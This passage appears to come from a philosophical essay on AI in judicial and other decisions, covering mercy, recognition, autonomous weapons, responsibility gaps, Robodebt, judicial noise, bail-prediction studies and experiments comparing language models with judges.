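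Choosing a sentence within the range avoids most of this problem. If 12 months is a just sentence for the burglary, the family had no right to another four. But the burglar still has a problem, because mercy is a gift the judge may withhold. An equally repentant man might get 16 months the next day because the judge warms to him less, and that inconsistency is bad in itself. Many offenders would sensibly prefer a reliable discount to the hope of a judge's kindness. Discretionary mercy still has some value, but a government that replaced most of it with generous rules wouldn't obviously be treating offenders worse.

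### If the burglar cannot tell

If both burglars get the same printed notice of a 12-month sentence, and neither ever learns whether a judge or a machine chose it, the judge has still been merciful to one of them. Similarly, an anonymous donation is a gift, unlike a bank error in your favour, even if all you can see is more money in your account.

It is less clear that her burglar is better off. He can't be grateful to her, or be encouraged that somebody had faith in him. There was no dialogue with him and no public condemnation. He received at best part of Susienka's recognition respect, which includes communicating the decision. The remaining difference is that somebody thought about him and wished him well.

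People do care about such things. If you learned that a program had written a friend's letter of condolence, you would probably be hurt, even if the letter had comforted you. But some of the hurt would come from being misled, and nobody has misled the burglar, who has never wondered where his sentence came from. The two notices differ whether or not he knows it, but he would be foolish to spend even an extra week in prison for that difference.

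### Distant judges and mere discomfort

In an ordinary courtroom the burglar can see who is judging him, but he may have little in common with her. Many judges come from comfortable families and have never known anyone who went to prison. Such a judge could in theory be tried for burglary, but she has no realistic prospect of it, so role-reversibility gives her little reason to be humble. She may also misread his behaviour, in which case their shared human nature hasn't produced the understanding that Wiggins describes. A language model that has learned from thousands of accounts of poverty and prison might describe the burglar's circumstances more accurately than she could. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges But It Can't Replace Them Yet*, a speaker named Forrest says that AI "is of us, but not actually us", which seems a good description of such a model.

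Social distance does less damage to solidarity, because recognising somebody as a fellow human being doesn't require knowing how they live. But people have often failed to recognise others in this way too, which is why the minority defendant in Greco's example might prefer a machine. Susienka, unlike Greco, is willing to let people who have experienced a pattern of biased treatment have an AI judge. This is a considerable concession, because it implies that the people who most need recognition may be the least likely to get it from a human judge.

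Those who appeal to shared humanity in the courtroom can answer the charge that they just dislike machines. Tasioulas discusses a similar charge about robot lovers, that revulsion at them is merely a "yuck factor", no more respectable than a racist's revulsion at mixed couples. He replies that we can say what is missing, because in a good romance both partners freely return each other's affection, and a mere instrument can't. Likewise, reciprocity, condemnation and mercy are reasons that people can examine and reject, unlike a feeling of disgust.

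Tasioulas also gives a case in which a machine may be preferable because it isn't human. An elderly person who needs help with bathing may be less embarrassed if the carer is a robot. So the worry can't be a general dislike of machines. Nobody wants another person's attention all the time, and a man awaiting sentence may want it even if the bather doesn't.

### Job applications that nobody reads

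Tasioulas quotes a 2018 Guardian article about job seekers. Harry, 24, had been searching for four months and was taking four or five automated tests a week for shop jobs. Rejections often arrived instantly. Some companies delayed the email, presumably so that applicants would think a person had spent time on their application. Robert, a plumber, found it "a bit dehumanising" that he could never get through to an employer. Tasioulas thinks the process is cold and possibly disrespectful, even if the software chooses as well as the average recruiter.

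The delayed emails are a real-life version of the burglar's printed notice. Most applicants would probably call the delay a trick, though it would be a kindness if they wanted only to feel that someone had considered them.

The arguments from sentencing apply unevenly to hiring. An employer who rejects Harry isn't condemning him, but role-reversibility is more realistic than in court, since most recruiters have been rejected for jobs themselves. A recruiter with several equally good candidates can also show something like mercy by taking a chance on the one who has been out of work longest. Software could follow a rule that favoured the unemployed, but it wouldn't be taking a chance on Harry in the same sense.

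Harry most clearly lacks recognition. He can go for months without anyone reading anything he sends, and no single rejection or employer is responsible for that. A shop with two thousand applicants can't read every form carefully, and a tired manager who glances at his for six seconds barely recognises him either.

One of Tasioulas's suggestions is to have human recruiters evaluate a random sample of applications. This does little for an individual application but could help a good deal over a long search. At four or five tests a week, Harry would take about 75 in four months. If every employer had a person read one application in 20, chosen at random, he could expect nearly four readings, and the chance that nobody would read any of the 75 is about 2 per cent (0.95⁷⁵). He would still usually not know which applications a person had read.

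### Weapons that select human targets

Tasioulas cites a UNESCO report that rejects weapons which find and attack people without human intervention, on the principle that machines should not make life-or-death decisions about humans. The report also describes handing the decision to kill to a machine as an affront to human dignity.

How much an enemy soldier loses when an autonomous weapon is used depends on what it replaces. A rifleman who sees him washing in a river may decide not to shoot, even if the law permits it. That is close to what Tasioulas means by mercy, and a weapon set to attack every enemy soldier in the area would never spare him in this way. But an artillery crew firing at a position on a map wouldn't either, because they never see him. War weakens recognition even when humans do all the killing. Weil's remark about passers-by comes from an essay on the *Iliad*, in which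 she adds that people move about as if those they could kill in a moment's impatience were not there.

The other claims fit war badly. Killing an enemy soldier doesn't condemn him, since he may have done nothing wrong. Role-reversibility counts against a remotely piloted drone as well as an autonomous one, because the pilot is human but sits thousands of miles from any danger. Susienka mostly leaves weapons aside, on the ground that her argument concerns duties within relationships such as a judge's to a defendant. (Robert Sparrow's objection that nobody could be responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes is a separate matter.)

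Foot's principle that no one is to come out against his fellow men can't apply straightforwardly to armies, which exist to do that. Solidarity can still limit how soldiers fight, most obviously by requiring them to spare an enemy who surrenders. Engineers could design a weapon to hold its fire when it detects raised hands or a white flag, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened young soldier. A soldier spared this way would have little reason to regret that nobody had recognised him as a fellow human being. The weapon might miss a surrender that a human would understand, such as when a wounded soldier can lift only one arm, but this is a problem of accuracy that better engineering could solve.

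## How accountability gaps arise

If an autonomous weapon fails to recognise a surrender and kills a wounded man, better engineering may prevent similar deaths, but his family will still want somebody to answer for his death. If nobody can fittingly answer for it, there is an accountability gap, which most philosophers call a "responsibility gap". Philosophers disagree about how common such gaps are, and about whether learning machines cause them or only make an old problem easier to see.

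### Machines that learn

The usual argument starts from the idea that responsibility requires control and foresight. The makers and users of a learning system can't fully control or foresee what it does in a particular case, so they have an excuse when it does harm. The system can't answer for the harm either, so no one is accountable for it.

Matthias (2004) reached this conclusion in *The responsibility gap* by comparing learning machines with ordinary devices. In his view, a manufacturer transfers control of a device to the user by supplying an operating manual, because the manual explains what the device will do. People divide responsibility for candles in the same way, even though candles don't need a manual. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

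He then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible for the loss, and that society bears the losses from accidents like this. In his next version, the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on data it had gathered on Mars.

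His less exotic example is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but that doesn't guarantee any one passenger a short wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and its makers can't remove them all in advance.

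Matthias thinks programmers have been losing control gradually. A programmer who writes code line by line can inspect every instruction, and Matthias holds her responsible for whatever goes wrong. If she trains a neural network instead, she can only discover what it has learned by testing it. In genetic programming, where a computer breeds many programs and keeps the successful ones, nobody writes the final program. Society must therefore give up such machines or accept the gap, and he considers the first option unrealistic because simpler programs can't do the same work.

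The same could happen in sentencing. Suppose a court's system has learned from old transcripts that offenders who apologise briefly tend to get longer sentences. A burglar who speaks through an interpreter says little, and the system gives him 22 months when it would have given a fluent speaker 18. No engineer wrote a rule about interpreters or knew that the system in effect had one. The ministry had seen good results in tests, and the clerk only uploaded the file.

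In one respect this burglar is better placed than the executive. The lift keeps learning while people use it, whereas developers often train a model and freeze it before release. The ministry could have tested the version it planned to use by running the same files through it with long apologies and then with short ones. That would have restored some foresight, but only about the differences somebody thought to test.

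Another of Matthias's examples suggests that people can be excused for reasons other than lack of control. He describes a program for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. He concludes that nobody can justly blame them when a healthy patient gets a frightening result, provided that everyone knew the program's limits. This seems right, but the designers did control how often false alarms happened, so their good answer to the patient is that they made a defensible choice.

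### A war crime with nobody to try

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whom a court could try instead. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, blaming them for the choices of a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, because officers accept a similar risk when they order an artillery barrage, knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place. But an autonomous weapon is meant to select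 its own targets, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its selection. A court can't punish the machine either if, as Sparrow argues, the machine can't suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear responsibility themselves. The comparison is apt, but it also weakens his case that no one is responsible. Most people would hold a commander responsible for sending armed children into a village, and his inability to control them would make his conduct worse. Someone who knowingly creates an accountability gap can likewise be to blame for the harm that results.

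Sparrow would agree that creating the gap is wrong. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can take responsibility for the deaths in it, since otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He makes an exception for occasional accidents, but not for a type of weapon that usually leaves nobody responsible. He similarly objects to anti-personnel mines, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for who dies. Deploying highly autonomous weapons is therefore unfair to the people they kill or, if a court punishes the officer anyway, to the officer.

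His conclusion applies to fewer weapons than the title suggests. He thinks a missile that follows its target after a soldier fires it raises no new problem. The accountability gap arises only when a weapon makes its own decisions in some stronger sense, and he admits that nobody can say exactly where that threshold is.

### Many hands

Organisations can produce accountability gaps without any learning machines. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined the same problem in computing in the 1990s.

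The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software contained errors, and the manufacturer had tested it inadequately, exaggerated its reliability and investigated early accident reports badly. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because most of them did not concern patients' safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, since each failure might have been harmless without the others.

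The Therac-25 ran on instructions its programmers wrote by hand, and it did not learn. Matthias says that errors in such machines are always the programmer's, but that is too simple if a careful hospital or a better-designed screen would have prevented the same error from hurting anyone.

Still, when many hands are involved, an investigator can find people who could have acted differently. They can share the blame, even if nobody can work out the exact shares. With the self-steering vehicle on Mars, by contrast, an investigator might examine everyone's work and find no mistake. In real cases the two problems often occur together. If the burglar's lawyer asked about his 22 months, the ministry might refer her to the software company, which might say that the court's transcripts were misleading. Some of these excuses might be valid, but she would have trouble telling which.

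### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that philosophers have treated several problems as one. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The case of the burglar and his interpreter could involve all four.

| Gap | What is missing | The burglar's 22 months |
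|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The engineers, the ministry and the clerk all have reasonable excuses |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | Court staff can't tell the burglar why he got 22 months |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their conduct to a public forum | The software company won't tell parliament how it built the system |
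| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Everyone assumes that someone else has tested the system on interpreted hearings |

They think gaps in culpability matter because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and because victims may turn on a scapegoat. Moral accountability is less threatening than blame. Friends ask each other, without accusation, why they turned down a job, and a patient may ask a doctor about a diagnosis in the same spirit. If the diagnosis came from a system the doctor doesn't understand, she can't give the patient a proper answer.

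The public gap has more to do with how governments organise their work. Officials who dealt with claimants in person had some discretion over their cases. When an agency automates the process, much of that discretion passes to the people who turn the legislation into software. Some of them work for private companies, and few outsiders examine their work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, in which contractors could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

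A lack of active responsibility may not be a gap. One proposed example is a manager who sincerely believes that protecting her users' privacy is not her job. Attitudes like hers are a common cause of harm, but if she is wrong, the victims can hold her responsible for it.

The distinctions are useful because different gaps need different remedies. Parliament could force the company to disclose its methods, which would help with public accountability but might show that nobody had been careless. Compensation could help the burglar, but it wouldn't explain why he got 22 months. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise "solutionism", the hope that a technical tool or a new law will be enough by itself. They also argue that systems that don't learn can produce gaps, and an Australian welfare scheme is a good test of this claim.

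### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. Welfare claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office generally held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. If the two did not seem to match and the claimant didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the scheme averaged the tax office's figure over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the claimant's actual earnings in each one.

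Averaging a person's annual income across fortnights can create a false debt. Suppose a claimant is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits, then stops claiming when she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. She now appears to have hidden $1,000 from the welfare office in each fortnight she claimed benefits, and she receives a demand for money she doesn't owe.

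In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way. The Federal Court approved a settlement with the claimants in 2021. The government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about $750 million of it. It gave up the debts, refunded what it had collected and paid a further $112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million, after new evidence about what officials had known led claimants to reopen the case.

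Much of that evidence came from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel witnesses, which reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. The proposal to cabinet did not mention this warning. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised, in a draft, that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The commission strongly criticised former ministers and senior officials and referred some people to other bodies for possible action.

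Consequences for individuals came slowly. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct. Some of those still employed were fined or demoted, but the service could not discipline people who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

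Matthias's explanation does not fit this case. The scheme relied on division, and anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that it would go wrong for people with irregular earnings. Officials could also have stopped using it at any time. They had the control and foresight that responsibility requires, so there was no gap in culpability. For several years, though, claimants struggled to get anyone to admit that the method was wrong. This serious failure of public accountability came mostly from people avoiding an answer they could have given.

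Automation did make the failure easier. Before the scheme, staff usually looked for better evidence, for instance from employers, before claiming that somebody owed money. An official who compared one woman's payslips with her supposed debt would probably have noticed the mistake. The scheme removed much of that work and left claimants to prove they did not owe the money. This let the government send far more demands, many of which no official had considered.

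The Dutch childcare benefits affair, over which the government resigned in January 2021, is a more mixed case. During the 2010s the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and it often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake on a form. It also used a risk model to help choose which applications staff would check. The model learned from past applications, so staff may have been unable to explain why a particular family had come under suspicion. But people had decided that the model should take account of whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the ruinous demands followed from a strict reading of the law that officials and judges accepted for years. The model may have created a gap in explaining who was checked, but not in explaining why those families had to repay so much.

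Both affairs show that an official who says "the computer did it" may be describing a choice that people made and could have changed. They don't rule out accountability gaps caused by learning systems.

### The sceptics

Some philosophers think those who argue for gaps excuse people too easily. Wood (2024) points out that, despite the hype about autonomous weapons, in almost every case somebody will obviously be responsible for deploying them and for what follows. The same could be true of a justice ministry. It can't predict which burglars its sentencing system will treat unfairly, but it may know from tests that about 1 sentence in 100 will be seriously wrong. If the system passes 5,000 sentences a year, the ministry should expect about 50 such mistakes and can't excuse each of them as a surprise.

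Ignorance of a particular fault isn't always an excuse. Many defendants need interpreters, so a ministry that never tested its system on interpreted hearings has probably been negligent. If the fault affected only speakers of one rare dialect, and careful testers had missed it, the ministry might have a good excuse.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think we can tolerate such cases. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms, provided that their makers reduce the risk as far as the technology allows, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for a learning system is the question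 in dispute.

A sentence that is too long also differs from bad luck. If lightning strikes the burglar, nobody has done anything to him. If he spends four extra months in prison, the state has kept him there when he had a right to be free. The state should release and compensate him even if a gap in culpability means nobody deserves blame, because a duty to put something right doesn't always depend on fault.

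Daniel Tigard denies that there are gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and we can't sensibly blame the machine either, the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, so again there is no gap. This works fairly well for blame, since people often look for a culprit when there isn't one, but less well for explanations. The burglar isn't mistaken to ask why he got 22 months, even if nobody can tell him.

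In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that autonomous systems create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. One reply is that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute seems to be partly about the word "gap", which suggests that something that ought to be there is missing. Königs could instead say that no one is responsible for certain harms and that we can often accept this.

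Whether we can accept a responsibility gap depends on what we want responsibility for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate about machines repeats an older one about the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment when someone treats us badly and gratitude when they treat us well. If these attitudes are central to responsibility, leaving a dead soldier's brother with nobody to resent is a serious problem. If responsibility is mainly a way to prevent harm and help victims, a safer weapon and a compensation fund might deal with most of the problem. But even the brother would presumably not want a weapon that killed more people by mistake just so that a court could punish someone each time.

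### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a gap. He is thinking of tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and meeting one means failing the other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors with too few ventilators had to choose which patients would get them. Even a doctor who chooses well may still feel that she wronged the patient she didn't save.

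He explains this feeling with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If a man believes he married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York and chooses Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. Williams thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires, because the obligation we don't act on doesn't disappear.

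People can cope with a tragic choice by convincing themselves that there was no real conflict, by deciding and living with the guilt, or by asking somebody else to decide, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Delegating spares them the burden but may pass it to another person. Danaher's example is Facebook's paid moderators, who review disturbing posts and suffer the distress that other users are spared. A machine could make a tragic choice without suffering. But this helps the person who delegates only if other people stop expecting them to answer for the result, so the benefit depends on leaving the accountability gap open.

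A lottery could also spare the doctor. Danaher accepts that drawing lots is sometimes best, but he thinks we often want a decision that weighs the considerations on each side, such as when a government divides money among hospitals. He would delegate only to a reliable system, and he worries that people who delegate too much will get worse at making moral decisions.

Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegating reduces responsibility. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are just as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the division that follows is open to criticism, which is part of the point of using an arbitrator. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, so little is lost when nobody is held responsible.

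Danaher's argument could help people who face no tragic choice avoid responsibility. Alan Rubel and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their own responsibility by handing a decision to a machine. They accuse Facebook of doing this when it blamed a complex algorithm for letting advertisers target antisemitic users. Danaher would require an open discussion of whether a decision really is tragic before anyone delegates it. But the officials behind Robodebt did not tell the cabinet that the scheme might be unlawful, so it is hard to be confident that officials like them would discuss this honestly.

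Sentencing can involve tragic choices. Suppose that the burglar is the only person who looks after his disabled mother. A prison sentence will harm her, while letting him go home may fail the family he robbed. A judge may lie awake over this decision, and leaving it to a machine would spare the judge that distress. But if a judge should bear the weight of a grave decision, as Susienka argues, some of the distress that Danaher wants to remove is an appropriate response to what the judge is doing. The mother might also take some comfort from knowing that the judge who imprisoned her son found the decision difficult.

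The case for welcoming an accountability gap is therefore stronger in the hospital than in the courtroom. The patient who doesn't get a ventilator has done nothing wrong, and the doctor who makes that choice isn't accusing him of anything. A judge who sentences a burglar is passing judgement on what he did, so the burglar can reasonably expect someone to defend the sentence.

### Decisions that harm nobody wrongly

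The proximate-decision-maker objection doesn't depend on anything going wrong. It would still apply even if the sceptics were right about every case in which something does, so that deployers answered for the risks they knew about or should have noticed, the state compensated everyone else, and the remaining harms were nobody's fault. When a machine gives the burglar a lawful and well-supported sentence of 18 months, there is nothing to blame anyone for, but nobody decided that he should get 18 months rather than 14.

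The burglar is complaining about the ministry's decision to sentence him in a way that left nobody to own the result. Tigard could apply his dilemma again and say that if nobody can own the choice of 18 months, it is a mistake to ask for an owner. But the state could have given the burglar a judge, whereas a man struck by lightning who asked for an owner would be asking for something nobody could have given him.

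Sparrow's remark about mines shows that this kind of gap can arise without artificial intelligence. An officer who lays a minefield beside a village may be fully responsible for doing so, and a court could convict him of a crime, in which case there is no gap in culpability. But if a mine kills a farmer, nobody decided that he should die rather than his neighbour.

The woman with the false debt is in a similar position. The Royal Commission could establish who had designed and approved Robodebt, but in many cases it could not have found an official who had looked at a claimant's earnings and concluded that she owed the money. It is less clear that the lack of such an official wronged her in addition to the false debt. She might not have cared who or what had worked out the figure if it had been right, but she would have had more reason to want a person to have made the judgement if the letter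 had also accused her of lying about her earnings.

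## Whether better outcomes can make up for the loss

The woman with the false debt mostly wanted the right figure, and some legal scholars think the burglar should look at his sentence the same way. If a machine would sentence people more accurately, consistently and quickly than judges do, they see little reason to insist on a judge.

### Judging by results

Volokh proposes a competition in which judges and a machine write opinions on the same cases and a panel of expert lawyers compares them. If the machine's opinions are at least as persuasive as the judges', and engineers can protect it from hackers, he thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* quotes him telling an audience at Stanford that it is hard to justify preferring judges who are "proven to produce a worse work product".

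The test holds machines to a standard that lawyers already apply to judges, and it doesn't require deciding first whether a machine understands anything. When Tasioulas wrote his 2023 chapter, no system had passed a test like it. Language models have since become much better at this kind of writing. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, a law professor who has run experiments on these models, said in an April 2026 lecture that their opinions can be hard to tell from human ones. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, replies that judging involves much more than sounding like a judge.

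Even someone who cares only about results should want a stricter test than Volokh's. A good writer could defend 14, 18 or 22 months for the burglary, and the panel might find all three opinions persuasive, so it would learn little about how the machine chose. The test also wouldn't catch the system that gave longer sentences to people who spoke through interpreters, because each opinion might be convincing by itself. To notice the pattern, the panel would have to read hundreds of opinions together, with the case files. Human judges might also do badly on this stricter test.

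The British legal writer Richard Susskind starts from what people need from courts. In *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) he criticises what he calls the "AI fallacy", the assumption that a machine can do human work only by copying how humans do it. Tasioulas repeats some of the figures behind his argument. Only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and courts have a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. (Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* gives a lower estimate for Brazil, 80 million.)

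Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's deposit and the local court takes six years to hear such cases. If a machine could decide her case next week, it would be odd to tell her she would lose a human judge's attention, since she was never going to get it in time. This is the most persuasive part of the outcome view. A government could hire more judges instead, but Tasioulas points out that voters are less willing to pay for courts than for health or security. Cheap machines might make them even less willing, until only rich litigants saw a judge. That danger is real, but it is hard to ask the tenant to wait six years to avert it.

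The argument is weaker for the burglar. The state is making him go to court, so he isn't trying to get access to it. A backlog can hurt him by making him wait, but he doesn't have an unmet need for a sentence.

Tasioulas calls the view that only results matter "obviously incorrect". He says people want to choose their own partners, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The example shows that other things matter besides results, but choosing a partner is valuable largely because the choice is your own, and the burglar won't choose his sentence under either system. The earlier comparison between a judge who explains her sentence and one who reads out a figure from a sealed envelope is closer to the burglar's situation, because somebody else decides in both cases.

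### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that human judgement varies far more than most people realise. Bias pushes judgements in one direction, whereas noise scatters them. Tasioulas describes the three kinds of noise that they distinguish, and each could affect the burglar:

- Occasion noise: the same judge gives him 20 months rather than 16 because her football team lost at the weekend.
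- Level noise: he happens to get a judge who is harsher than her colleagues with everyone.
- Pattern noise: his judge is severe with burglars and lenient with fraudsters, while the judge next door does the opposite.

Their most striking example is the American asylum system. Among judges who were randomly assigned applications, one admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Sunstein points out that an algorithm would give an applicant the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday, and wouldn't treat her differently because the previous five applications had succeeded. He and his co-authors think that noise sometimes violates people's rights.

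A machine can also be consistently wrong, as Sunstein accepts. If a judge misunderstands how remorse should affect a sentence, her mistake affects only the people who come before her, but a national system that made the same mistake would repeat it in every case. The repetition might at least make the mistake easier to find and correct.

Sunstein's claim also fits language models less well than older algorithms. These models usually choose their words partly at random, and a speaker at the Harvard Law School event criticised the "random and arbitrary choices" in their design. Engineers can remove most of the randomness, but no two burglars have identical files, and a model might still react to a turn of phrase that a judge would ignore.

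### Telling noise from reasonable disagreement

Tasioulas replies that much of what looks like noise may be acceptable variation between rationally eligible options. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the single best career for them. Similarly, three judges who would sentence the burglar to 14, 18 and 22 months respectively needn't have made a mistake.

He distinguishes this from variation in which some judges depart from the law, which is plainly bad. He thinks intuitions differ about whether two people with identical cases should be able to get different lawful sentences. In his 2022 essay, he says there is no guarantee that one way of balancing consistency against a judge's freedom to choose will turn out best. But he doesn't explain how to tell reasonable variation from noise, which a government would need to know if it wanted to reduce noise.

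It would help to know what caused the variation. A judge who gives the burglar 22 months because of a football result has chosen a sentence within the range, but for a reason unrelated to the case. So variation isn't always justified just because it falls within the range of eligible sentences. Researchers could look for such unjustified variation by checking whether sentences change with the day of the week, or by giving a judge the same file twice, several months apart.

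They could also show judges each other's sentences, with the names removed. Suppose the judge who chose 18 months reads the reasons for 14. If she says she wouldn't have chosen 14 but can see why someone would, both sentences are probably eligible. If she says 14 is indefensible, at least one of the judges is mistaken about the case.

Sometimes the variation is too large to put down to reasonable disagreement. The asylum judges received their cases at random, so their applicants should have been broadly similar. At those rates, if the strictest and the most lenient judge had considered the same 100 people, the lenient one would have admitted at least 83 whom the strict one refused. For both judges to be right to choose as they did, either answer would have to be reasonable in at least 83 of the 100 cases. That is hard to believe, especially as asylum law is supposed to protect anyone who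 meets its definition of a refugee. A spread from 14 to 22 months in burglars' sentences is much easier to defend.

These methods work better for a whole court than for one case. A burglar sentenced to 22 months can't tell whether his judge had good reasons or was influenced by a bad weekend, because her written explanation might be the same either way. If his cellmate got 14 months for an identical burglary, learning that both sentences were reasonable may not comfort him much.

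A legislature that shared his concern could narrow the sentencing range instead of using a machine. If the range went from 12–24 months to 16–20, the largest possible gap between two such burglars' sentences would fall from a year to four months, and a judge would still sentence each of them. But judges would have less room to show mercy or allow for unusual cases.

### Bail decisions in New York

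The best-known evidence that machines can improve on judges comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied records from New York City, where a judge deciding on bail was supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. *Artificial Jurisprudence*, an article in a student journal, presents the study as a contest between man and machine over more than half a million defendants who appeared between 2008 and 2013.

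Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, using the current charge, the defendant's record and their age. Testing it was difficult, because nobody can know whether a person whom a judge jailed would have returned to court. But some judges were more lenient than others, and defendants got a lenient or strict judge more or less by chance. The researchers therefore took the people whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

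They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates.

These are large gains, although they come from a simulation on old records. "Better" had a clear meaning in the study, because a released defendant either returned to court or didn't. But as Tasioulas says about bail in general, judges have other things to consider, such as what will happen to the defendant's children. On the study's measure, a judge who released a risky defendant because she was a single mother made a bad prediction. Leaving out such reasons affects the two estimates differently. Concern for dependants is usually a reason to release people, so an algorithm that jailed 41.9 per cent fewer defendants would probably have served that concern quite well too.

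Sentencing has no result that anyone can check in this way. If the burglar never steals again, 18 months may have been the right sentence, or 12 months might have worked just as well, or he may have deserved more regardless of what he did next.

### Language models compared with judges

Researchers who compare language models with judges therefore need another measure of good judging, and they have chosen quite different ones. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an invented appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

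Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but precedent did not. The opposite was true of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of law students in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, with little success. The 31 judges were divided between four versions of the case, with only about eight seeing each one, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges in general. But if a good judge is one who follows precedent, the model did better than these judges.

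Posner and Saran don't assume that. They point out that most people wouldn't consider the students qualified to be judges, and they think whether the model was better or worse depends on questions about the nature of law that scholars have argued over for centuries. Their blog post about the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude wrote and they lightly edited, concludes that courts should use AI in ways that respect the unique value of human judgement.

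In his lecture, Posner described a further experiment about which state's law applies to a dispute. Judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules correctly every time. This seems to clearly favour the models, since such questions often have a right answer, but the experiment counted every departure from the law as an error. Some legal standards are deliberately flexible, and a judge who departs from the obvious reading of one may be using it as intended.

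*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is closer to the burglar's case. It compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this closeness as a sign of accuracy. It acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that models that do better on this measure must be closer to any plausible correct answer.

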